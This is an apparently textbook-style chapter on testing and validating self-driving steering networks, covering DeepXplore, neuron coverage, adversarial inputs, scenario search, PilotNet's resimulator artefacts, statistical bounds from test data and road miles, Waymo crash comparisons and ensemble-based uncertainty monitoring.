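Another way to do without correct answers is to give the same image to several networks trained for the same task. If one steers left and the others steer right, at least one of them is probably wrong. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, built a tool that alters images until the networks disagree. For networks that choose between categories, it picks one network and increases

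(the other networks' confidence in the original answer) − λ₁ · (the chosen network's confidence in it) + λ₂ · (the output of a unit that no test has activated yet)

The tool uses backpropagation to change the image while keeping the weights fixed. To keep the images realistic, Pei and colleagues allowed only certain changes, such as lightening or darkening the whole image or adding small black rectangles to represent dirt on the lens.

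DeepXplore tested 15 networks, including three variants of NVIDIA's 2016 steering network. Starting from 2,000 images for each variant, it found 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 inputs that made the variants steer differently. In one example, a network correctly steered left on the original image but steered right, into a guard rail, on a slightly darker version.

Comparing the outputs of several networks misses any mistake that all of them make. Pei and colleagues trained their three steering networks on the same Udacity recordings, so all three could make the same mistake in a situation missing from those recordings. For a regressor, the tester also has to decide how far apart two outputs must be to count as a disagreement.

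### Does neuron coverage find faults?

The last term in DeepXplore's objective rewards neuron coverage, the share of units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. Pei and colleagues introduced this measure to replace code coverage, because ten random images executed all the code of their driving networks but activated at most 3.9 per cent of the units.

Tian and colleagues used neuron coverage to decide which image alterations to combine. Starting from 100 images, they produced 254 altered images this way, which activated 88 per cent of the units in one part of Chauffeur. Applying seven types of alteration to the same 100 images, at ten strengths each, produced 7,000 images, which activated only 75 per cent of the units.

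Tests with high coverage can still miss a fault, as in the three-unit network that steers off the road when the car is far to the right. Two tests, at offsets of −0.7 m and 0.52 m, activate all three units, so with a threshold of zero the coverage is 100 per cent. Their outputs, 0.005 and −0.0022, both steer the car back towards the centre. The fault appears only further to the right, where the third unit's output is large enough to outweigh the first unit's.

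The original studies provide little evidence that coverage predicts faults. Tian and colleagues compared coverage with the steering angle and found rank correlations between −0.11 and 0.78 for the three networks. This suggests that different units respond to different bends, but it doesn't show that tests with higher coverage find more faults. In one experiment by Pei and colleagues on handwritten digits, adding the coverage term reduced the number of disagreements from 871 to 776. They argue that the term makes the failures more varied, which matters because repeated examples of the same failure add little information. But they measured variety by how much the pixels had changed from the starting image, which doesn't show whether the failures had different causes.

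Later studies were more critical of coverage. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, found that increasing coverage led to fewer detected defects and less natural test images. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several coverage measures with the number of faults found and reported that significant positive correlations were rare. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggested that the earlier tools succeeded because they were already searching for inputs that fool the network, and that this search probably found the faults regardless of coverage.

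Neural Coverage (NLC), a newer measure proposed in 2023, measures how widely the units' outputs vary instead of counting units above a threshold. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that adding tests can lower its value. If two tests give a unit outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set includes both original tests.

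NLC's developers suggested ignoring any test that lowers the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In this example it is 100 if the large outputs come first and 62.5 if the small ones do. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42 per cent. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

Kim and colleagues also point out that coverage differs from the ability to reveal faults. In ordinary software, a single test that exposes a bug usually covers less code than a broad set of tests that exposes none. Neuron coverage may help a tester notice that a set of tests is narrow, but high coverage is poor evidence that a steering network is safe.

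### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is an ordinary input with a small change chosen to cause a large error. For a regressor, the search looks for the change δ that moves the output most:

maximise |f(x + δ) − f(x)|, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

For very small changes, f(x + δ) is roughly f(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …, where each g is the derivative of the output with respect to one pixel value. If each pixel value can change by at most ε, the output can change by at most about ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + …). Larger pixel changes switch units on or off, which changes the derivatives, so the search has to recalculate them as it goes.

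Random noise is a weak test because most of its effects cancel. PilotNet's early images have 40,755 values. Suppose changing any one of them by one brightness step changes the curvature by 0.0000001. If every value moves one step up or down at random, the curvature typically changes by about 0.00002. The change is about 200 times as large, 0.004, if every value moves one step in the harmful direction, which is enough to put a car on a straight road into a turn with a radius of roughly 245 m.

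A change coordinated across the whole image is unlikely to happen by accident, but it matters if an attacker can alter what the camera sees, and it shows how sensitive the network can be. Kim and colleagues note that most studies of neuron coverage use adversarial inputs as their examples of faults. They argue that ordinary and borderline situations matter at least as much when checking that a network works properly.

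A large error in a single frame may do less harm than a small error that lasts for seconds, such as one caused by dirt on the lens. A tester has to simulate whole drives to find lasting errors.

### Scenarios and guided search

A scenario describes a kind of event, such as another vehicle moving into the car's lane, and leaves some details open. In this example, the open details, called parameters, are the gap between the vehicles, their difference in speed, how quickly the other vehicle changes lane and the height of the sun. The tester gives each parameter a range, such as 10 to 50 m for the gap, and the simulator runs the scenario with values chosen from these ranges.

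Trying every combination soon becomes impractical. Six parameters with ten values each give a million runs, and at ten seconds per run that is 116 days of simulated driving. Random choices can miss small dangerous regions, as the rover study by Lin and colleagues showed. Testers therefore use a measure of danger to guide the search. A common choice is the time to collision:

time to collision = gap / closing speed

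A gap of 20 m that shrinks by 10 m/s gives two seconds. If the gap isn't shrinking, the time to collision is infinite. A simple search works as follows:

1. Run the scenario with random values and record the lowest time to collision in each run.
2. Keep the most dangerous runs and change their values slightly.
3. Repeat until a collision occurs or the computing time runs out.
4. Start again from different values, to avoid finding the same failure repeatedly.

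Suppose a vehicle cuts in front of a car and keeps a constant speed. The car takes one second to react, then brakes at 6 m/s² until the speeds match.

| Starting gap | Closing speed | Lowest time to collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 5 m/s | 7 s | Pass |
| 25 m | 8 m/s | 2.1 s | Pass |
| 20 m | 10 m/s | 0.75 s | Pass |
| 15 m | 10 m/s | 0 s | Collision |

If a tester recorded only whether each run passed, the first three runs would look the same. The falling times show that smaller gaps and higher closing speeds are worth trying next.

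The search will also find collisions that no driver could avoid. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the car in this example needs 18.3 m to avoid a collision, and it would need 8.3 m even if it braked at once. A collision that starts from a gap of 15 m is therefore due to the slow reaction, but one that starts from 5 m would happen with any controller. The share of unavoidable collisions can be large, as it was in the braking study by Akinwande and colleagues.

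The choice of safety measure limits which failures the search can find. Time to collision, for example, is infinite for a car following five metres behind a lorry at the same speed, even though the car could not stop in time if the lorry braked hard. For a steering network, the smallest distance between a wheel and the edge of the lane is usually a more useful measure. Regulators also use scenarios, but mainly as fixed tests that a vehicle has to pass.

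### Where the simulated images come from

A camera network needs an image at every step, and simulators can supply it in three ways:

| Method | Images | Response to the network's steering | New situations | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic simulation | Computer graphics | Full | Yes | Images may not look real |
| Replay | Unchanged recordings | None | No | Errors can't build up |
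| Re-rendering | Recordings altered to show a new viewpoint | Within a limited distance of the recorded path | Mostly recorded roads and weather | Alterations leave distortions |

With synthetic simulation, a tester can move the sun or make a child run into the road. But Bojarski and colleagues warn that road textures, glare and even slight colour errors in the camera, which are hard to reproduce, can affect a vision network. Replay uses real images, but the network's steering doesn't change them, so the test is open-loop.

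NVIDIA's group chose re-rendering because it combines real images with closed-loop driving. The group's program, the Augmented Resimulator, moves a simulated car according to the network's output. At each step it takes the recorded frame closest to the car's new position and warps it to show the view from there. The program counts a failure if a wheel touches the edge of the lane, which human labellers have marked. It also counts one if the car strays too far from the recorded path, and then puts the car back in the centre of the road.

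This program let the group repeat the exact situation in which a real car had failed, without building a virtual town. It could not change the time of day or take an exit that the recording car had driven past. The warping also treated the ground as flat, which bent lamp posts and trees whenever the simulated car left the recorded path, and this distortion turned out to be the most serious problem.

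### How PilotNet exploited its simulator

For years, each new version of PilotNet that did better in the resimulator also did better on the road, so the group came to rely on the resimulator. Its main score was the mean distance between failures, the distance driven divided by the number of failures. In mid-2019, after the group added training data and adjusted the network and the choice of examples, the score kept rising, but driving on real roads became less stable.

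The first clue came when some recordings of lane changes were accidentally included in the tests. Networks trained only to stay in their lane performed the lane changes perfectly, even though nothing in the image of the road could have indicated that the human driver was about to change lanes.

Bojarski and colleagues eventually realised that the networks were steering by distortions in the simulated images. When the simulated car is exactly where the recording car was, the program doesn't need to warp the image. If the car moves to one side, the warping creates distortions that show which way it has moved. A network can therefore follow the human driver's path by steering so that the distortions disappear, and it gets an excellent score because the human drove safely. On a real road there are no such distortions, so the network loses this cue.

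The networks had learned this cue in training because the group used the same kind of warping to create its off-course training images. The target for each image was a path back to where the human had driven, and the distortion revealed exactly how far away that was. The problem persisted even with perfectly flat artificial scenes. The networks seemed able to use pixel-level traces of the warping that people can't see.

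The developers tried many changes and kept those that raised the resimulator's score, which unintentionally rewarded versions that exploited its distortions. For example, one version might drive 400 km between failures both on the road and in the resimulator, while another drives 250 km on the road but 550 km in the resimulator because it uses the distortions. A developer who looks only at the resimulator would choose the second version, even though it fails more often on the road. Bojarski and colleagues compare their own work to gradient descent carried out by people, with the resimulator's score as the goal.

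### Measuring the use of distortions

The group then designed a test to detect such networks. A driver drove the same route on New Jersey's Garden State Parkway twice, first close to the left edge of the lane and then close to its right edge. The group ran each network in the resimulator on both recordings. A network that steers by the road should take the same path both times, while one that steers by the distortions should drift towards the side the driver had kept to.

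The artefact score, which the group calls the MAPA score (for "model affinity to perturbation artifacts"), measures this drift:

score = ½ · |(y_L − y_avg) / h_L + (y_R − y_avg) / h_R| × 100%

Here y_L and y_R are the network's average distances from the lane centre on the left-biased and right-biased recordings, y_avg is the average of the two, and h_L and h_R are the human driver's distances. Positive values are to the left of the lane centre.

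In the paper's example, the human drives 1 m left of the centre and then 1 m right, so h_L = 1 and h_R = −1. The network drives 0.5 m to the left and then 0.5 m to the right, so y_L = 0.5, y_R = −0.5 and y_avg = 0. The score is

½ · |0.5/1 + (−0.5)/(−1)| × 100% = ½ · (0.5 + 0.5) × 100% = 50%

The network has followed the human halfway. If it also drove 20 cm too far left, the two distances would be 0.7 m and −0.3 m. Subtracting their average, 0.2 m, gives 0.5 m and −0.5 m again, so the score is still 50 per cent. A network that drives the same distance too far left on both recordings, 20 cm, scores zero. The score therefore shows whether a network uses the distortions, but not whether it drives well.

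When the human is equally far from the centre on both drives, the formula divides the distance between the network's two paths by the distance between the human's two paths. Otherwise it is less accurate. If the human drives 1 m left of the centre and then 0.5 m right, a network that copies both paths exactly scores 112.5 per cent instead of the intended 100. Always dividing the first distance by the second would avoid this error.

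### The fix

Networks trained to follow the human driver's path and tuned for a high resimulator score often had artefact scores above 50 per cent. After Bojarski and colleagues switched the training target to the lane centre, the artefact scores fell below 5 per cent, and the group reports excellent driving in road tests.

The new target worked because human drivers don't stay exactly in the centre of the lane; their position typically varies by about 20 cm. Suppose the recording car was 20 cm left of the centre and the program shifts the image another 50 cm to the left. The correct response is to move 70 cm to the right, but the distortion only shows the 50 cm shift. A network that relies on the distortion alone will typically be wrong by 20 cm, while one that finds the lane markings can get the answer right. Training therefore teaches the network to rely more on the lane markings, although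 the distortions still contain useful information.

A score of 5 per cent means that if the human's two paths are 2 m apart, the network's two paths are still 10 cm apart. The test also covers only sideways shifts, so it would not detect a network that used some other flaw in the simulator, such as unrealistic lighting.

### How to check a simulator

Developers who use a simulator to choose between networks also need to validate the simulator. The most direct check is to compare images. Bojarski and colleagues moved a real camera between two known positions, warped the first image to match the second and subtracted one from the other. Values near zero showed that the program was shifting the viewpoint correctly. This is a good way to find programming errors, but it could not rule out the 2019 problem, because the networks responded to differences too small for people to see.

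Testers can also give the network a real image and a simulated image of the same place, and measure how much the curvature it outputs changes. This ignores visual differences that don't affect the steering. Small errors can build up over a drive, so testers also repeat a test-track manoeuvre in the simulator, with the same starting speed and position, and compare the two paths.

A simulator used to choose between networks should, most importantly, rank them in the same order as road tests do. Researchers often report a correlation as evidence of this. But Cao and colleagues, for example, compared their two-stage score only with another simulation, so their high correlation doesn't show how well the score or the simulation predicts driving on a road.

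A high correlation can also hide disagreement about which networks are best. If a study includes many networks that drive poorly, almost any test will separate them from the good ones, but a developer usually has to choose between several good versions.

PilotNet shows that a simulator's results can also stop matching road results over time. The resimulator had been a good guide for successive versions, but repeatedly choosing the version with the highest score also favoured any network that exploited the simulator's flaws. Validating the simulator in 2018 would not have been enough for the networks of 2019. Developers should therefore keep one simulator out of the selection process, preferably one that produces its images by a different method, and use it only to check the final choice. They also need to keep testing the chosen networks on real roads.

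### Finding failures and estimating how often they happen

A search is designed to find failures, so the number of failures it finds is not a failure rate. A guided search that produces 500 collisions in 1,000 runs may have run half its tests in one dangerous part of the scenario. Likewise, DeepTest's 6,339 failures don't indicate how often its three networks would fail in a day's driving.

To estimate a failure rate, a tester also has to know how often each scenario occurs on the road. Suppose a car fails in half of all runs of a scenario that occurs once every 10 million km. That scenario causes one failure every 20 million km. In another scenario, the car fails once in 1,000 runs, but the scenario occurs every 10 km, so it causes one failure every 10,000 km. A search would probably find the first problem within minutes and might miss the second, which causes 2,000 times as many failures.

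Testers can estimate how often failures would occur in real traffic by weighting each simulated run by how common its situation is. The estimate depends on data about real traffic and on the simulator being accurate in both common and rare situations. A search that finds no failures doesn't show that failures are rare, because it may have missed the situations where they occur. But a single failure that engineers can reproduce on a test track is useful even if nobody knows how common it is, because they can look for its cause and correct it.

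## What test data and road miles can show

To estimate how often a network fails, a tester needs a sample that represents its normal use. The easiest sample to get is a set of recorded frames held back from training, and the most convincing is a record of miles driven on real roads. With either, the rarer a failure is, the more data a tester needs to show that it is rare.

### Held-out frames

Suppose a developer accepts a predicted curvature if it lies within 0.001 of the target, and checks N held-out frames. Let p̂ be the share of those frames with an error outside the tolerance, and p the share in the whole population of frames that they came from. If the frames are independent, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the sample looks better than the population by t or more:

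P(p̂ ≤ p − t) ≤ e^(−2Nt²)

Setting the right side to 5 per cent and solving for t gives a one-sided bound. With 95 per cent confidence,

p ≤ p̂ + √(ln 20 / (2N))

For 10,000 frames the square root is 0.0122, so the bound adds about 1.2 percentage points. If 50 of the frames (0.5 per cent) are outside the tolerance, the true share is at most 1.7 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This means that a tester who repeats the procedure many times will get a bound that is too low at most once in 20 times.

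The bound is the same for a network with 250,000 weights as for one with 34 billion, because it depends only on the count of bad frames. But the developer has to choose the network before looking at the results. If the developer tries 100 versions on the same frames and keeps the best, ln 20 becomes ln 2,000 and the margin grows to 1.9 points.

Hoeffding's bound is loose when errors are rare. If none of the 10,000 frames is outside the tolerance, an exact calculation limits the share of bad frames to 0.03 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent from Hoeffding's bound. Even 0.03 per cent is a lot of errors for a car. At 30 frames a second, a network that is 99.99 per cent accurate produces a bad frame about every five and a half minutes.

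An error on a single frame rarely matters, but errors tend to occur on consecutive frames. A network with scattered single-frame errors could have the same error rate as one that is right for more than four and a half hours and then wrong for 50 frames in a row. The second network would steer badly for 1.7 seconds, which could take the car off the road.

Runs of errors also make the statistics less reliable. At ten frames a second, 10,000 consecutive frames cover less than 17 minutes of driving, and five seconds of glare can spoil 50 of them. A tester who counts these as 50 independent observations will be far too confident in the results.

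A safer method is to count each drive as one observation. The share of bad frames in a drive is a number between 0 and 1, and Hoeffding's inequality also holds for averages of such numbers. If the 10,000 frames come from 100 drives, 100 from each, N is 100 and the margin is 12 percentage points instead of 1.2. Recording more drives reduces this margin, but taking more frames from the same 100 drives does not.

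These bounds also cover only frames from human driving, so they don't limit the rate of crashes once the network steers.

### Distance between takeovers

Road tests avoid that problem. For their 2016 network, Bojarski and colleagues measured autonomy, the percentage of time the network could drive the car. In simulation they counted an intervention whenever the car was more than a metre from the lane centre, and assumed that each one would cost six seconds while a person took control, re-centred the car and switched self-steering back on:

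autonomy = (1 − 6 × interventions / elapsed seconds) × 100%

"End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars" counts each intervention in simulation as six seconds of human driving, so ten interventions in ten minutes give an autonomy score of 90 per cent. On the road, it reports that the car steered itself for about 98 per cent of the time on a typical drive in New Jersey. If each intervention there also took six seconds, the driver would have intervened about once every five minutes.

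By 2020 the group was measuring the average distance between takeovers. An early PilotNet averaged about 10 km on the Garden State Parkway, and the best version in 2020 averaged about 500 km on highways. On one 1,300 km round trip from New Jersey to North Carolina, partly in heavy rain and at night, a person had to take over only once on the highway. One takeover is too few to estimate the average precisely. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval from that trip alone runs from about 230 km to more than 50,000 km.

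These figures are old, but companies still use takeover counts, which leave out a good deal. The 2016 figure excluded lane changes and turns from one road to another. The 2020 figure excluded places where highways split or merge, where PilotNet had trouble with exit ramps. In PilotNet's first road tests, adaptive cruise control managed the car's speed, so those tests covered only steering.

The number of takeovers also depends on the driver. A nervous driver takes over before anything has gone wrong, while a trusting one lets the car correct itself. A takeover doesn't show what would have happened without it. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the research organisation RAND, points out that developers can reconstruct this afterwards. But the reconstruction relies on a model of the car and everybody around it. The count also gives a takeover the same weight whether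 the car was brushing a lane marking on an empty road or drifting towards a lorry.

For these reasons, takeover distance is useful mainly for comparing versions of one system on one route with the same drivers. It can't show that a car is safe without a driver. The natural evidence for that is the car's crash record.

### The zero-failure rule

If a car has a constant chance F of failing in any mile, independently of the other miles, the chance of driving n miles without a failure is

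(1 − F)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nF)

A high failure rate makes a long clean record unlikely. The 95 per cent bound is the rate at which the chance of such a record has fallen to 5 per cent:

e^(−nF) = 0.05, so F = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

For example, the 2016 network drove ten miles on the Garden State Parkway without an intervention. By this rule, the drive shows only that the network needed an intervention less than once every 3.3 miles on average.

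Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to deaths. In 2013, traffic in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a fleet's rate is no higher, the fleet must drive

n = ln 20 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. A tester who accepts 50 per cent confidence, which the car industry sometimes does for components, needs only about 64 million miles.

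The distance needed to support the same claim rises to about 435 million miles if the fleet has one death and about 580 million if it has two. These totals assume that the tester decides in advance how far to drive. A tester who keeps driving after each death until the figures look good will reach a false conclusion more than one time in 20.

Matching the human rate is also a modest goal. To show that a fleet is better, Kalra and Paddock assume a true rate λ below the human rate H and calculate

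n = λ · ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

The two numbers in the numerator correspond to 95 per cent confidence and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. A fleet that is 20 per cent better than human drivers needs 11 billion miles. Less severe events are more common, so they need far fewer:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without any event to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
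|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

However, a low rate of minor crashes need not mean a low rate of deaths. A car that never scrapes a bumper but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian at night would do well on minor crashes (bottom row) but badly on deaths (top row).

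The blog Driverless Future disputes RAND's benchmark because it counts deaths rather than fatal crashes, and the number of people who die in a crash depends on more than the driver. The post gives 35,091 deaths in 32,166 fatal crashes, a ratio that would raise the 275 million miles to about 300 million.

A second mismatch works in the other direction. A crash between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles, while a fleet operator counts every crash that one of its vehicles is in. Waymo gives national figures for 2022 of 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet that crashed as often as people do would look nearly 1.8 times as bad when compared with the first figure. RAND's rate of 190 per 100 million miles also counts crashes rather than crashed vehicles, so it is too strict a benchmark for a fleet.

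Human driving also changes, which is why Kalra and Paddock call the human benchmark a moving target. The US traffic death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

The RAND report concluded that developers could not prove safety through test driving alone before release. That is still true for deaths, but fleets are now larger than any in the report's examples. Waymo's cars had covered 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, a figure quoted in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. At almost 4 million miles a week, they cover RAND's 275 million miles in about 16 months.

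### What the driverless fleets show

The best evidence on driverless cars is about Waymo, because it publishes its mileage and its competitors publish little or none. Its safety data page compares its crashes on surface streets with those of all human drivers on surface streets in the same counties. Waymo weights the human rates towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Through June 2026, Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with any reported injury and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or death.

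The page shows its confidence intervals only as bars on charts, but readers can estimate them from the published rates. The injury figure corresponds to about 182 crashes, compared with 1,023 expected at the human rate. Allowing for chance in Waymo's own count, the reduction is between 79 and 85 per cent. The serious-injury figure is based on three crashes, compared with 58 expected, and the interval for that reduction is about 85 to 99 per cent.

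In 2025, a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers applied the same methods to 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, the paper found 92 per cent fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections. An earlier peer-reviewed comparison, over 7.1 million miles, found an 80 per cent lower rate of injury crashes.

The most useful independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. *Rise of the machines*, a preprint by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Federal rules at the time required operators to report even trivial contacts, which human drivers rarely report. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 incidents involving several companies' automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have called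 the police. They kept the doubtful cases, which counts against the automated vehicles.

That left Waymo with 64 crashes in driverless operation, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.25 to 0.40, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower.

The two analyses agree closely on the size of the reduction in injury crashes, but not on how often people crash:

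| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |

The gap is wider in San Francisco, with human rates of 6.71 and 1.27. Waymo multiplies the human figure by about 1.5 to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. The rest of the gap probably comes mostly from the choice of area, since Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas and did not weight them by where Waymo drives. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, Waymo's overall reduction would still be 74 per cent. It is reassuring that two quite different methods give nearly the same percentage, but both human rates are still estimates.

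The results for individual cities and crash types are much less certain. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3 per cent higher than the human one, based on only two crashes. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead far less often than human drivers did, with a ratio of 0.09. Other drivers ran into Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often, but that interval includes no difference. The ratio for crashes involving cyclists was 1.19, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so 50 million miles were too few to show whether cyclists were better or worse off. Waymo's larger count is much better evidence on cyclists, with nine injury crashes compared with 65 expected at the human rate.

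Some of the advantage may not come from better driving. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo crashes involved an empty car, with nobody inside to injure, but that can't explain the lower rate of crashes of all severities. Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of crashes by human drivers, and no mileage data exist that would let Teoh and colleagues adjust for this.

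The choice of comparison group also matters, because average human drivers include drunk, tired and distracted ones. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. Insurance claims allow a slightly closer comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* summarises a study of 25.3 million miles that the reinsurer Swiss Re did with Waymo. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance, Waymo had 86 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims.

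*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing the mix of crash types, so it can include every company that files federal reports. Its results agree in direction with those of the rate studies, but the mix of crash types can't show how often a fleet crashes.

### What critics dispute

Few critics now deny that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers in the places where they operate. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, calls them safer "on a limited scale" in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo's comparison excludes motorways, and none of its cities gets much snow.

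The campaign group Families for Safe Streets thinks the safety standard is too low. In Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, its policy counsel Marco Conner asks for independent verification that driverless cars are at least ten times safer than people on average, and never worse in any single set of operating conditions. Waymo's figures meet the tenfold standard for serious injuries, at about 19 times safer, but not for all injury crashes, at less than six times. Safety in each set of conditions is harder to test statistically because every extra category of road, weather or city splits the same miles into smaller samples, as Austin's two crashes show.

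Phil Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion of RAND's calculation, argues that safety depends not only on the net failure rate but also on concentrated risks, such as a transfer of risk from one group to another or driving that would count as negligent in a person. For example, a fleet could halve total injuries while doubling those among wheelchair users. This seems right, and driving more miles does not remove the problem unless someone looks for such groups.

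The largest remaining gap in the evidence is on deaths. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to RAND's 275 million, but the zero-failure rule does not apply to them because Waymo publishes no separate count of fatal crashes. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. RAND's benchmark also includes motorways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out.

These results depend on the whole service, including the laser scanners, detailed maps, the separate layer that checks trajectories, remote staff and the company's decisions about where to operate. Keeping to the speed limit and removing drunk drivers would prevent many crashes even if the trajectory generator were mediocre. The figures therefore can't show how often Waymo's learned components are wrong, and they provide almost no evidence about another company's network, even one with the same architecture.

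### When the software changes

They also combine many versions of the software, and retraining can change every weight. Different kinds of evidence survive this to different degrees:

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Human crash rates, tests of sensors and brakes | Still valid if the hardware and the roads stay the same |
| Held-out frames, test scenarios, records of past failures | Reusable, but the developer has to run the new network on them |
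| Formal proofs about the network | Valid only for the old weights, so the verifier has to run again |
| Takeover distances and crash rates | Describe the old version |

The bottom row is the expensive one, since nobody can drive the old miles again with the new software.

Waymo defends pooling the miles driven by its different software releases. It argues that splitting them would leave too few miles for each version, and that safety researchers routinely pool different products, for instance when they estimate the effect of automatic emergency braking across several manufacturers. Recent software also accounts for much of the total, since Waymo drove 37 per cent of its miles in the first half of 2026. Teoh and colleagues note that their figure of 68 per cent is consistent with the 64 and 55 per cent found in earlier studies, and take this as a sign that Waymo has maintained its level of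 safety as the technology developed.

A developer's procedures can add some support to the evidence from test data and road miles. Bojarski and colleagues added training data in small batches, trained a preliminary network on each enlarged set and compared it with the previous version. If performance fell, they examined the new data before continuing. A long series of updates without a serious drop in performance is some evidence that the process is reliable, and the same process will produce the next update.

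But a development process with a good record can still produce a bad release. PilotNet's takeover distance sometimes fell after an improvement. For example, when engineers made the controller follow the predicted path more closely, the change exposed errors in the path that the old controller had smoothed out. The group's simulator also didn't reveal the 2019 decline. Pooling measures the average effect of the versions that have already driven, and a single bad release would barely change that average until it had done a lot of harm.

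The rarer the crashes a bad release causes, the longer it takes to detect the problem from crash data. Suppose an update doubles Waymo's rate of injury crashes from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles. Detecting the change reliably would take about 15 million miles. If the whole fleet ran the new version, it would drive that far in roughly four weeks and have about 20 injury crashes instead of ten. If the update doubled only the rate of serious crashes, which is about 60 times lower, the same test would need some 900 million miles, or more than four years. By then the developer would have replaced the software many times. Kalra and Paddock wrote in 2016 that verifying changes in performance would take many millions of miles.

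A developer can get more out of the old miles by replaying the recordings and comparing the two versions' outputs. Like a learner and its expert, the two versions meet the same situations until they first differ, so the new one can fail where the old one succeeded only after that point. In symbols,

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of first differences

The inequality is only a guide for regressors, because the outputs of two versions never match exactly. Engineers can use it to concentrate their review and simulated miles where the outputs differ most. It also explains why the old evidence applies better to a small patch than to a new architecture trained from scratch.

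Insurers use credibility weighting to blend new data with past experience that is only partly relevant. Suppose a safety team gives data from earlier versions a tenth of its full weight. Waymo's record then counts as about 18 injury crashes in 27 million miles. If a new version has five injury crashes in its first 4 million miles, its rate is 1.25 per million miles, and the blended estimate is about 0.75. With full weight on the earlier data, the estimate would be 0.68, and the new version's higher crash rate would barely affect it. The estimate depends heavily on the weight, but no crash data can determine that weight for a version that has never driven without a person at the wheel.

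## Monitoring and limiting the network while it runs

A network that has passed its tests can still receive an input unlike anything in its training data. A plain regressor returns a number either way, without indicating whether the input was familiar. For example, if the two-unit steering network receives an offset of 50 m, which is far off the road, it outputs a curvature of −0.498, a left turn with a radius of two metres. Nothing in the output marks this value as less trustworthy than the −0.003 it gives for an offset of half a metre.

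At PilotNet's 2017 demonstration in Las Vegas, sunshine and new banners changed the camera images. PilotNet kept producing steering commands, but they were worse, and Bojarski and colleagues learned of the problem from how the car drove. A car in traffic has to detect such a change automatically, within seconds.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training and those in operation. The sunshine in Las Vegas caused covariate shift, a kind in which the inputs change but the right answer for a given input stays the same.

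### Noise and missing data

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in what is being predicted. If half of all drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, more recordings of the same scene won't reduce the uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. For example, if the training data contain no gravel in bright sun, adding recordings of it would reduce the uncertainty.

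A network can learn to output a variance with its prediction, but this variance estimates only the noise, so it may be small in an unfamiliar scene even when the prediction is wrong.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of networks trained for the same task from different random starting weights, sometimes on different portions of the data. If each of M members predicts a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ², and μ̄ is the average of the means, the total variance is

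(1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

The left-hand term estimates the noise. The right-hand term is the disagreement between members, which estimates the uncertainty from missing data.

The two-unit network and its faulty three-unit version make a small ensemble. Their outputs are identical when the car is at most 0.5 m to the right of the lane centre, as it was in all the recorded driving. At 0.8 m, they output −0.006 and 0.009. The average, 0.0015, is useless for steering, but the standard deviation, 0.0075, is a clear warning.

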